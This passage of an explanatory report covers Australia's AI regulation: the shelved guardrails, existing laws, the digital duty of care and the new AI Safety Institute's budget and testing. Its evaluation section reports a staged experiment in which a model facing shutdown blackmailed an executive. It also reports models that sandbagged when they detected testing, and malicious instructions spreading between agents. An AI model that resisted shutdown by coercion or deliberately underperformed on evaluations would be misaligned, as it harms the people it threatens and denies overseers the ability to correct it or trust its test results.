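Observers described the fate of the guardrails differently. The journalist Chris Johnson's *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025) reported both that Labor had "dumped" them and that it had paused work on them. Johnson concluded that the government had given business what it wanted, though he thought the Plan also partly met union demands to put workers at the centre of AI policy. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* stated more definitely that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the guardrails would not become mandatory.

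### The government's reasons

The government's main reason appears in the Plan's safety chapter, where the Department of Industry, Science and Resources called Australia's existing legal frameworks "robust" and said that regulators actively enforce them and continually adapt them to new risks. MinterEllison read the light regulation as an attempt to speed up investment, which would fit the Plan's first goal.

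The government repeated this position on 1 April 2026 in its response to the Senate committee. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that AI was moving fast and regulation had to keep pace. It described its approach as practical, risk-based and aimed at emerging threats. It grouped the 13 recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted or rejected each one. It answered the call for an AI Act by saying established laws would remain the foundation, without mentioning the guardrails or explaining what had changed since 2024.

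The department was clearer on some other subjects, including copyright. It confirmed that the government was not considering an exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers train AI on protected works without permission. But the government had not adopted the committee's proposals for paying creators and was still consulting on licensing.

### Did the government contradict itself?

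Critics accused the government of ignoring its own findings. In January 2024 the industry department had concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". Greens senator David Shoebridge said Australians deserved real protections, "not glib assurances" that existing laws were good enough, according to the Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. Academics argued in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* that the decision was also out of step with public opinion.

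The government can fairly reply that fixing inadequate laws does not require a new Act. In 2024 it listed amending existing laws as one of its three options. Some of the evidence had also changed by the time of the Plan. For example, Treasury had reviewed consumer law and found it broadly fit to deal with AI.

All three options in the 2024 paper would have given the guardrails some legal form, but the Plan did not commit the government to writing them into existing laws. Nor did it explain the main gap, that existing laws often apply too late and do not cover developers. A finding that consumer law works reasonably well for buyers of faulty products does not resolve that problem. The critics are right on this point, though their case is weaker for industries such as medical devices, where regulators already check products before sale.

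Some targeted amendments are faster, as defenders of the change can also argue, but others have taken years. Parliament changed the criminal law on sexual deepfakes in August 2024, before the department had published its guardrails proposal. In 2022, the Attorney-General's Department proposed a right to information about automated decisions. In April 2026, the government was still considering that proposal and still developing the legal framework for automated decisions by federal agencies that it had accepted after the Robodebt inquiry.

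An AI Act might have been no quicker than amending existing laws. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that the European Union's Act would apply its rules for general-purpose models after 12 months, most other rules after 24 and those for high-risk systems after 36. If Australia had passed a similar law in mid-2025 with the same delays, developers of general-purpose models would have had duties from mid-2026, but the rules for high-risk systems, such as the hospital's, might not have applied until 2028. Amendments were therefore more likely to be the faster way to address narrow harms with an obvious remedy, and an Act the faster way to impose duties on developers.

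The argument about cost is also only partly convincing. *Australia's AI Plan*, by the law firm Mallesons, confirms that dropping the guardrails reduced the compliance burden on companies. A café that uses AI to write menus would have saved little, because the guardrails were never meant for such low-risk uses. The hospital and the developer would have saved more. But if regulators eventually write their own AI rules, a company that works in health, finance and education may have to follow three sets. The department warned of this cost in 2024 but did not estimate it.

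### How much would the guardrails have done about catastrophic risk?

The department considered catastrophic risk when it wrote the proposal. One reason it gave for acting before harm occurs was that AI could be used as a weapon. It also noted that governments take a precautionary approach to other uncertain dangers, such as those from chemicals and medicines. It was less certain about loss of human control, writing that the likelihood and severity were unclear because researchers had done little work on it.

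Most of the guardrails would have done almost nothing about these dangers. For example, requiring a hospital to tell patients about its software and handle their complaints would not have made a biological attack less likely. The relevant duties were on developers, who would have had to protect their systems, test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and tell the Australian government about training runs for the most advanced models that might have such abilities.

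If a developer had found that its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the guardrails would have required it to record the finding, reduce the risk and complete a conformity assessment before release. The proposal did not set a level of danger above which the developer would have had to withhold the model, although the department suggested that severe risks might lead a developer to reconsider a particular use. A developer that assessed itself could have judged its safeguards adequate and released the model. A regulator might have disagreed, but the department had put off deciding the regulator's enforcement powers.

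The government would also have needed people who could check developers' tests, but in 2024 it had no AI safety institute. The Plan later provided for one but dropped the duty to test, so the Institute would have to rely on developers' cooperation for any unpublished information.

The guardrails also had gaps after release. The hospital would have had to report serious failures to the developer, but the department did not clearly propose that the developer report them to the government, and only described a European rule of that kind. A clear Australian rule might have shortened the three months OpenAI took to tell the government about the Medicare portal incident of June 2026.

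Even a much stricter law would have had limited effect, because most of the leading models come from overseas. If Australia had made safety testing a condition of selling a model to Australians, developers might have improved the same model for everyone rather than build a separate version for a small market. They might also have released it in Australia later or not at all. Australian hospitals would then have lost a useful tool, while someone overseas could still have used the model to make a virus that spread to Australia. Models published for anyone to download would have been even harder to control, and the department was still asking what duties their developers should have.

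## Relying on existing laws and regulators

Having dropped the mandatory guardrails, the federal government relies on laws that Parliament mostly wrote without AI in mind. Regulators use their existing powers and report any gaps in the law to the Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if this is not enough.

### What brings each law into play

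Each law needs something to set it off, such as a sale, a patient or a workplace, and AI can do harm without one.

| Law | Regulator | Trigger | One gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission; state and territory agencies | A business misleads a customer, uses an unfair contract term or sells a faulty or unsafe product | A shop can use personal data to raise one customer's price without misleading her |
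| Privacy law | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | An organisation collects, uses or discloses personal information | What AI infers about a person may not clearly count as information "about" her |
| Online safety law | eSafety Commissioner | Harmful material or conduct online; under a new duty, a foreseeable risk of it | The focus is on harm through online services, not on what a model could do elsewhere |
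| Medical devices law | Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | A maker intends its software for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis | Patients also ask general chatbots for diagnoses |
| Workplace safety law | Mostly state and territory regulators | Work creates a risk to someone's health or safety | Software can rank a worker unfairly without harming her health |
| Critical infrastructure law | Department of Home Affairs | A business runs an asset of a kind that the law lists | Many data centres that train or run AI may not be on the list |

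The medical devices law does the most to prevent harm. A company must generally have its device on the TGA's register before selling it, so the regulator can ask for evidence before anyone gets hurt. But this duty depends on the purpose the maker gives the product. Software sold to find tumours in scans is a medical device, but a general chatbot isn't, even if a patient uploads a scan and relies on the answer just as much.

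Workplace safety law can also apply before anyone is injured, because employers have to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If software set the packing pace in a warehouse so high that staff risked hurting their backs, the employer would have to lower it, just as if a manager had set it.

Treasury's October 2025 review of consumer law found that people who buy AI products have the same protections, including safety protections, as people who buy other goods. Nine months later, ministers were looking for ways to address retail surveillance pricing and "agentic commerce", in which software shops on someone's behalf. If a website tricked that software into booking the more expensive of two flights, a court would have to decide whether the site had misled the traveller, who never saw the page. Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation* attributes the government's change of position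 to AI products becoming more capable and their interactions with consumers more complex. Those changes are a good reason to review the law again, but they also show how quickly a finding that the law is adequate can become outdated.

### The duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose some of their automated decisions. Parliament created the duty in 2024 in a first round of privacy reform that also gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Tranche 2 Privacy Act Reforms* (2026).

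The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It can therefore still apply when a person gives the final approval. The organisation must state in its privacy policy which kinds of decision it makes this way and which kinds of personal information the program uses.

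This duty is modest. A woman whose rental application failed could learn from the agency's privacy policy that software helps to screen tenants, but not why it gave her a low rating, and the duty gives her no right to have the decision reviewed. Lander & Rogers likewise describe the obligations as mainly about transparency. Still, knowing that software was involved gives her a reason to ask questions, and a regulator can compare what an organisation publishes with what it does.

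### The five priorities of July 2026

Rowland and colleagues gave each of their five AI safety priorities a lead minister but no deadline.

- **Digital duty of care.** Parliament passed the law on 25 November.
- **Second-round privacy reform.** The government published a draft bill on 31 August. It had apparently not introduced the bill to Parliament by early December.
- **Workplace safety.** Ministers promised to pursue it in a forum of government, employers and unions, where it is one of five agreed topics.
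- **Consumer protection.** Ministers promised to examine options for changing consumer law.
- **Automated decisions in government.** The attorney-general promised a framework for federal agencies.

Parliament passed the duty of care to fill a gap in the online safety regime. The government's own review had found that the regime had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The existing rules mostly dealt with harm after it occurred. The new duty requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and it will replace the current industry codes and standards.

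The duty covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps (Goel, 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*). Platforms will have to give the regulator a risk assessment at least once a year and notify it before making significant changes that could create new risks. A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $109.2 million or 5% of its global turnover, whichever is greater. People who suffer loss or damage can also sue, alone or as a group. Low-risk small businesses are exempt, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave a café's website as an example (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

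In October the House of Representatives added a provision on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that services must protect children from this behaviour, but children may still use chatbots. Some press reports nevertheless called the provision a ban.

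The Senate approved the bill by 36 votes to 23, with the Coalition opposed. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that DIGI, a lobby group for technology companies, called the process rushed and the law too vague. It also objected to letting the regulator use fake accounts and see information about how people use online services. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, even though DIGI's members will have to pay for compliance, because a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will consider a reasonable step.

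The privacy bill would change more of the law that applies to everyday AI. At present an organisation may collect personal information that is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities. A business that builds profiles of people can meet that test fairly easily. The draft would require collection, use and disclosure to be fair and reasonable. It would also cover information that "relates to" a person, which would include more of what AI infers from their behaviour, according to Mondaq's *Australia's Privacy Act Reforms* (2026). People could ask large platforms to erase their data, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026) reported in September that the government had told businesses it intended to introduce the bill before the end of the year.

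### Were the priorities only old promises?

Henry Fraser complained in IDM that most of the July list was old, and he is right. The royal commission into Robodebt recommended reform of automated decisions in July 2023. The government promised a digital duty of care in November 2024 and had made little visible progress almost a year later, according to The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban*. It had also promised to consult on more privacy reform in 2024. Only the consumer item was fairly new, and it was hard to reconcile with Treasury's finding.

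However, the duty of care, an old promise, did become law. Fraser had considered it a possible bright spot and asked whether the government could deliver it or would let it drift. The duty went from a published draft to an act of Parliament in less than three months, and the privacy draft appeared six weeks after the July announcement. The list may have helped by making individual ministers responsible, though officials had been consulting on the duty since November 2025 and might have finished at about the same time without the list.

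His other criticism, that nobody had explained how the pieces fit together, has held up better. A chatbot company could soon answer to the eSafety Commissioner for harm to children, to the privacy regulator for its data and to the consumer regulator for its advertising, but none of the three would be specifically responsible for checking whether the company's next model was dangerous.

### Government as a user of AI

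Federal agencies must follow extra rules when they use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy requires them to name officials accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. Home Affairs' security framework sets conditions for authorising AI systems in departments and similar bodies. These rules are internal to government, so if an agency ignores them, a member of the public generally has to rely on existing remedies, such as complaining to the ombudsman or challenging the decision in court.

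In 2025 Parliament's public accounts and audit committee called for firmer rules. Its first recommendation was to survey public servants about which AI they used, what they used it for, what training they had and how well they understood its risks. This suggests that the government did not already have good information on these questions.

The committee also wanted a working group, within 12 months, to consider a standalone AI law and mandatory rules for the whole federal public sector. The rules would ban agencies from using AI to monitor their staff and set clear limits on AI's role in decisions. The group would also decide who should enforce the rules. The committee recommended guidance that defines each kind of AI separately, because a program that applies a fixed formula to a payment can fail differently from a chatbot that drafts letters.

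The committee also proposed a permanent joint committee of Parliament that would have had to approve federal rules on public servants' use of AI and any related statutory appointments. The temporary committee that Parliament created in August 2026 had no such veto. A veto would have made it harder for an agency to write weak rules for itself, but it could also have delayed urgent changes until the committee met.

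Unlike most defendants, the government provides services that people can't get elsewhere. Someone who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks, but a welfare recipient can't change welfare agencies. The lack of a framework for automated decisions is therefore more serious than its place at the end of the July list suggests.

### A biased lending tool

Suppose an Australian bank buys software to score loan applications, and the software wrongly marks down women who have taken time off work to raise children. Sex discrimination law covers lending, and it can apply even if the bank never gave the software data on applicants' sex, because a rule that disadvantages women is unlawful unless the bank can show that the rule is reasonable.

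A rejected applicant could complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which would try to settle the dispute, and could then go to court. Financial regulators could also act. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission oversees how lenders treat customers, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority supervises how banks manage risk. Even before anyone complained, a supervisor might ask how the bank had tested the software. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists both among the regulators that give guidance on AI.

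The main difficulty is finding the bias. The applicant sees only her own rejection, and there may be a good reason for it. The pattern appears only across thousands of applications, in records that the bank holds. After 10 December she can at least find out from the bank's privacy policy that it uses software for such decisions.

Suppose she wins two years later. The court could award her compensation, and the bank would have good reason to fix the tool. But by then she might have lost the house she wanted, and other women might never learn that they had a claim. The law would still have largely worked, because the bank is in Australia, has a licence to protect and can pay. If the fault lay in a model built overseas, the bank could try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

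### An attack from rented computers

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks, describes a much harder case in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, its December 2025 submission to a review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. In the scenario, someone overseas rents computing power in a Sydney data centre and uses it to train and run a model built for cyberattacks, which begins to attack Australian banks. Australia's signals intelligence agency traces the attacks to the data centre, but the operator can't quickly tell which customer is responsible.

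The charity argues that the Act would not cover such a data centre. Section 12F counts a data centre as critical if it wholly or primarily serves governments or the operators of other critical infrastructure. A centre with many ordinary customers may not qualify, however important it is. The charity cites a real example, the $7 billion campus that OpenAI and the data-centre company NEXTDC plan to build in Sydney. A model trained there might later be used in every hospital, but training it would not be a service provided mainly to hospitals.

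If that reading is right, the operator would not have to prepare a risk management program or report cyberattacks under the Act. Good Ancestors adds that the government could not use section 35AQ, which lets it direct a company during a serious incident, to make the operator cut off the attacker.

The Act as it stood when the charity wrote supports the charity's point about coverage better than its point about directions. Under section 35AB, which Parliament added in 2021, the minister can authorise a direction only if an attack affects a critical infrastructure asset. But the direction may concern another asset in a critical infrastructure sector, and data storage and processing is one of those sectors. The attack in this scenario hits banks, and major banks are critical infrastructure, so the minister could probably authorise a direction to the data centre even if the centre itself was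 not a critical infrastructure asset. The minister could do this only if there was a material risk of serious damage to the country's stability, defence or security, no other regulatory system could offer a practical response, and the operator was unwilling or unable to deal with the problem itself.

Registration would also achieve less than the scenario suggests. The Act's register records who owns or controls an asset, so it would not identify a customer who rented some of its processors for a month. That would require a separate duty on the operator to check its customers' identities, as banks do.

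The gap is therefore mostly in preparation. The government could probably step in once banks were failing, but before then it might not know that the data centre had weak security or that an intruder had stolen a model from it. Good Ancestors propose covering centres that train or run widely used models, whoever their customers are. They cite Singapore, which amended its cybersecurity law in 2024 to cover digital services whose failure would disrupt many businesses. Singapore's test fits AI better than one based on customers, though the government would have to set a threshold that excluded small centres.

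The charity also wants the Act to cover AI models, since the owner of a building can't make a model safe. That would be a much larger change, because critical infrastructure law has traditionally dealt with things like ports and power stations, which stay in one place and have a known operator. An overseas developer can update a model every few weeks.

### When the harm is large and the developer is overseas

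Existing laws work reasonably well in the bank case because a particular person has suffered a loss and someone in Australia can be held responsible. Now suppose thieves copy a model with strong hacking abilities from an American developer and use it to shut down electricity networks in several countries, including Australia.

Most of the laws in the table would do little about the developer. No Australian bought the stolen copy, and the theft may not have involved anyone's personal information. The model was not a medical device or part of an Australian workplace. The duty of care might apply to the developer's public chatbot, but the thieves were not using it, and households that lost power were not harmed as users of an online service. Critical infrastructure law would help most, because Australian electricity companies already have to plan for such attacks and report them. It could limit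 the damage in Australia, but it would not make the developer guard its model any better. Police could pursue the thieves under computer crime laws if they could identify and reach them.

A lawsuit would come after the damage was done, too late to help a patient who had died when a hospital lost power. It would also be hard to win, because the developer could blame the thieves and the victims could blame the electricity companies for weak defences. A developer that lost might be unable to pay for damage on that scale.

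The threat of a penalty can still change behaviour in advance. A fine of 5% of global turnover is large enough to matter to an overseas company, and the American ambassador's objections to the duty of care suggest that American companies expect the duty to affect them. But deterrence works best when a company believes that a regulator will detect a breach and can prove who caused the harm. It works less well against a remote danger that the company doesn't believe in, or one so large that the company would not survive to pay the fine.

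Technology-neutral law can impose duties before harm occurs. The TGA can ask for evidence before a device goes on sale, and the duty of care requires risk assessments every year. Parliament could impose similar duties on the developers of powerful models, whether or not the law mentioned AI. It would have to decide what should trigger those duties, because a dangerous model can exist for months before anyone in Australia buys it, uses it at work or is harmed by it.

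## The Australian AI Safety Institute

The federal government has made the Australian AI Safety Institute responsible for testing new AI models for danger. The institute opened in mid-2026, about two years after Australia promised to create one.

### The promise in Seoul and the wait that followed

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at an international AI summit in May 2024. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page describes the declaration as a commitment to advance the science of AI safety. Charlton went further at a joint press conference, telling reporters that Australia had committed in Seoul to establish its own institute (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

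Almost a year after the summit, The Strategist, the website of a defence and security think tank, published *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), which called Australia the only signatory that had not met its commitments. The article warned against depending on other countries for technical knowledge of AI risks, because governments had used such dependence as leverage in other areas of security. It also argued that an institute would be politically easier than an AI Act. An American industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had already complained to the Trump administration about Australia's plan to regulate high-risk models.

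In March 2025, Australian AI experts published an open letter asking for both an institute and an AI Act. Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, and a week later the government set aside the mandatory guardrails.

Charlton explained the preference for an institute by saying that rules written that day would be out of date in six to twelve months, while a team of experts could keep learning. This is a good argument against fixing technical details in law, but a weaker one against a simple duty to let someone test a model, which would date much more slowly.

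Ayres expected the Institute to be running early in 2026. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) pointed out that the Institute was still recruiting in March. Its first general manager started in May, and in July Charlton said the Institute was in its first month of operations.

### Goals, staff and first projects

The Institute has three goals:

- analyse and test new AI models and applications
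- help regulators and agencies respond to new AI risks and harms
- shape how companies develop and deploy AI, and how countries govern it, in Australia's interests

The general manager, Kate Conroy, is a philosopher who has worked mostly on the military and government use of AI. According to ABC News (2026), she co-wrote a framework for AI in government that became the national standard in 2024. She also remains the air force's lead on responsible AI, and in that role she helped introduce an AI system on its Poseidon patrol aircraft. The system presents data to the crew but leaves the decisions to them. In a 2022 paper she warned about what could happen to military personnel if commanders delegated more wartime decisions to AI. Her experience is therefore more in how people keep control of AI than in engineering frontier models.

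The department advertised for a head of research and testing with about five years of empirical research experience, typically in a field such as machine learning. Charlton said in July that the team included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon was about to start as its safety science research lead. He did not say how many staff it had.

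Charlton described two research projects. In the first, the Institute and the Gradient Institute are studying what happens when many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, interact. For example, one company's purchasing agent might pass a false invoice to another company's payment agent without either company noticing. A malicious instruction could spread through a network of agents in the same way. The second, led by CSIRO with help from the Institute and British partners, concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It explores how humans can check the work of very capable systems at scale. He expected results by the end of 2026.

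### How an evaluation works

The Institute can test a public chatbot, or a model published for download, without the developer's permission. But a public chatbot may refuse a dangerous request, which shows that its safeguards work but does not show what it could do if someone got around them. To find that out, testers usually need a version with the safeguards switched off, and to find it out before release they need early access, both of which only the developer can provide.

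The testers then choose a danger and design a task that would reveal it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' advertisement for the head of testing lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, stronger hacking, loss of human control, and influence over what people believe, along with wider risks to society. For hacking, testers might put the model in a sealed copy of a company's network and record how far it gets. For biology, they might compare its answers to practical laboratory questions with specialists' answers.

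Loss of control is harder to test because nobody wants to wait for a real case. Charlton's speech described how a laboratory can stage one. Researchers at an AI company gave a model control of a fictional firm's email, where it could read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In 96% of trials the model tried to blackmail him. The experiment shows that the model was capable of blackmail, but not how often it would attempt it in an ordinary office, because the researchers had designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour.

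A good test result can also mislead. If a model behaves well in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, which is far too high for software that handles a million requests a day. Testers may also have given the model poor tools or instructions, in which case a better-equipped attacker would get more out of it. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, mentions experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and underperformed. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability that testers did not find.

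Finally, the Institute reports its findings to people who can act on them. The head of testing advises senior officials and regulators and manages the Institute's publications, while the Centre rewrites the findings as advice for business. If the Institute found that a model was good at breaking into hospital software, it could warn health agencies and one of its technical partners, the Australian Signals Directorate, which is the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. Those agencies could then help hospitals fix the weaknesses. The Institute can't change the model, so most of the protection would come from the hospitals.

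Charlton said that the Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners. He named no models and gave no results, and the Institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of a particular frontier model by early December 2026. But Australia has contributed to several joint tests through an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They covered how countries test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. The Australian AI Safety Institute credits this work to Australia and its researchers. The work is evidence that the country has people who can do such tests, but it is little evidence of what the new unit has added.

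### $29.9 million, and 17 times as much in Britain

The press usually gives the Institute's budget as $29.9 million over four years. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a budget table prepared for a Senate committee, lists $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The $0.1 million difference is probably due to rounding. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reported almost $30 million a year, which is about four times the budgeted amount.

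The Institute's funding averages about $7.5 million a year over four years, and its permanent funding from 2029–30 is only about 6% higher. The mid-year budget update that funded the Institute also included $225 million for the government's own adoption of AI, about seven and a half times the Institute's four-year total. The government does not appear to have increased the Institute's budget since.

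At the November press conference, Ayres promised that the Institute would be "funded to do its job properly". In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, argues that its funding is too low. She calls for $100 million a year and says the UK AI Security Institute gets 16 times as much as its Australian counterpart.

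Her ratio is about right. The British institute is usually said to get £66 million a year, which is about $125 million at $1.90 to the pound. That is just under 17 times $7.5 million, though a ten-cent change in the exchange rate would move the ratio by almost one. Against the $7.9 million that the Australian Institute will get from 2029–30, the ratio is 16.

Weatherall uses a different British figure, about $460 million from the 2025 spending review. She does not give the period, but the ratio would be about 15 if the money covered four years and 21 if it covered three. The gap is likely to widen, because the British government promised its institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the same exchange rate, the increase alone is more than seven times the Australian Institute's four-year budget.

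Britain has two and a half times as many people as Australia, which explains part of the difference. The table uses rounded populations, and Weatherall's figures for Canada and Singapore.

| Country | Average budget a year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | $10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | $11 million | $1.80 |
| United Kingdom | $125 million | $1.80 |

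By this measure Australia spends slightly more than Canada and about 15% of what Britain and Singapore spend. Australia's smaller population may explain why it spends less, but a thorough test of a model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one.

### Agreements with other institutes and with companies

Sharing work with other countries could help the institute make better use of a small budget. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 May 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on new AI capabilities and how best to test them, do joint research and support the international network. *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from Britain's Department for Science,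 Innovation and Technology, adds that staff exchanges are possible. These could be especially useful to a new institute, because much of the skill in testing is knowing why an experiment went wrong, which people learn by working with experienced testers. Neither government mentions money or access to unreleased models.

Charlton also dated a similar agreement with Canada to May, but the published text is dated 5 March. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers joint research, staff exchanges and work on deepfakes and other synthetic content. It creates no legal obligations, provides no money and does not authorise the two sides to share classified information, so some findings about weapons or hacking would be too sensitive to exchange under it.

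The government has also signed memorandums with AI companies. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, agreed to "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the Institute. Anthropic said in its own announcement that it would share findings on its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Microsoft signed a memorandum on 23 April. Under the department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company is to discuss methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and work with the Institute on people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

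Both memorandums are statements of intent with no legal effect. Neither sets a date by which the company must provide a model or specifies how much access the Institute would get. A company could stop cooperating just when it had something worrying to hide. Voluntary access can still produce real tests. The British institute was one of the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release because of its dangers.

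### What the Institute cannot do

The Institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. If a company refused to provide a new model before launch, the Institute could test it only after its public release, when millions of people might already be using it. If the Institute found a serious danger in a model it had received before launch, it could warn the developer and the government, but the developer could still release the model.

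The first announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), suggested a stronger role for the Institute. It said that the government would ensure the Institute had the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2025) reported that the Institute would be responsible for ensuring that businesses did not break the rules. Microsoft, trade unions and academics welcomed the plan. In practice, the Institute can help a regulator understand whether a company has broken the law, but the regulator has to enforce the law.

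In July Charlton compared AI to aircraft, which cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and said that unaligned AI should not enter critical infrastructure. Unlike an aviation regulator, which can ground a plane, the Institute cannot stop a model from being used. In November 2026 ministers proposed a regulator that would have some of the powers the Institute lacks, but it does not exist yet.

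Having no powers gives the Institute some advantages. A company may speak more openly to a scientist than to someone who can fine it, and an adviser can raise a concern before there is enough evidence for a court. But the Institute depends on goodwill from the companies it examines, and it might hesitate to publish a damning result if it could lose access to the next model.

### Is it too small to test frontier models?

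Henry Fraser wrote in IDM that AI is "eye-wateringly expensive to develop and test". Toby Walsh told ABC News that the Institute's big challenge would be providing meaningful advice with the money it had. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $7.5 million pays for 30 people for a year and leaves nothing for computing. Those 30 would have to cover biology, hacking, influence and loss of control, as well as advise regulators across the government and represent Australia abroad.

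Weatherall also compares the budgets of safety institutes with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. That comparison is less useful, because testing a model costs far less than building one. A few skilled people can find an important flaw with ordinary access to the model and a small computing budget. The Institute can also borrow British methods, use specialists at CSIRO and the Signals Directorate, and leave some tests to its partners.

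There are limits to what Australia can borrow from Britain. Testing methods can be shared freely, but a company that gives the British institute early access to a model may not allow it to share the results. The institute will also test what matters most to Britain, and is unlikely to give priority to, say, whether a model could attack the software that runs Australian mines. Relying on Britain would also leave Australia with some of the dependence that The Strategist argued an institute should reduce.

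Chaney argues that Britain gets early access because of its funding. Money surely helps, since a developer gains little from giving a model to people who lack the time or skill to test it. But Britain's institute also had a head start of more than two years and a record of published work. Tripling the Australian budget might not bring early access for some time, but it would let the Institute hire the people it needs to make use of that access.

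The present budget is probably enough for the Institute to join international tests, check some of the developers' claims and become expert in one or two areas, such as interactions between agents. It seems unlikely to pay for regular, independent testing of every major model for all the dangers on the department's list. The November proposal would add to the Institute's work by giving it a formal role in assessing models.

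### Will everyday harms crowd out the frontier?

Some experts want the Institute to concentrate on the most advanced models and what they may soon be able to do, while others want it to deal with discrimination, scams and unsafe products that already hurt people. The National AI Plan gives it both jobs, and Conroy has said she will take on both, with attention to harms that affect the most marginalised.

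Everyday harms have some advantages in this competition because they have identifiable victims, who complain to regulators and members of Parliament, and those regulators then ask the Institute for help, whereas nobody complains about a biological attack that has not happened. A minister facing a scandal about a companion chatbot is also likely to want the Institute's specialists that week, even if they are busy testing a frontier model. The government has not announced a minimum share of money or staff for frontier work to protect it from such requests.

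There is little sign of this so far. The department advertised for a head of testing with a deep understanding of frontier risks, and listed weapons and loss of control among the problems to assess. Both projects Charlton described concern the behaviour of advanced systems. The clearest exception is the planned work with Microsoft on emotional dependence. But six months is a short time, and early projects may not show what the Institute will do after several years of requests from other agencies.

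The two kinds of work also overlap. A method for catching an AI agent that leaks a customer's bank details could help catch one that leaks a government secret. Regulators who get useful help with chatbots may be more willing to listen to a warning about a less familiar risk. But knowing how biased software affects job applicants is little help in judging whether a model can help make a virus, so a team that spent most of its time on bias would be poorly prepared to assess that danger.

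### Sharing a department with the Centre

The Institute is part of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, which also carries out the National AI Plan, including its adoption goals. The department advertised Conroy's job as general manager in the lowest of the public service's three senior executive bands, which leaves several layers of officials between her and the minister. According to the advertisement, her duties include helping to make Australia a global leader in "developing and adopting AI technologies".

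This is the best documentary evidence of a conflict between the two aims. The person accountable for finding out whether AI is dangerous also has a formal duty to contribute to a plan for using more of it. The agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft also combine the aims. Ayres signed both, and each includes promises about safety research as well as promises about data centres, training and the use of AI in the public service. If the Institute found a serious flaw in either company's model, the same minister would be responsible for both the finding and the investment relationship. Both agreements include a statement that they give the company no preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, which is a useful safeguard but doesn't remove the awkwardness of the minister's dual role.

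The Centre can pass on the Institute's warnings and tell the Institute which tools businesses are buying, so that the Institute doesn't waste its limited time on systems hardly anyone uses.

Britain's institute belongs to a department that also promotes AI, but it has become one of the world's leading testers and has published its findings on a prominent model. Sharing a department therefore need not prevent a safety institute from doing good work, at least if it has a large budget and an established reputation. The Australian Institute has a smaller budget and a less established reputation, so it would find pressure harder to resist.

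There is no public record of the department softening or withholding any of the Institute's findings. But the Institute has published no evaluations of named models, so there has been little chance for such a record to appear. Publishing results on a fixed schedule, whether or not they suited the minister or the developer, would make any interference easier to see.

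## The Office of AI and the Australian AI Standards

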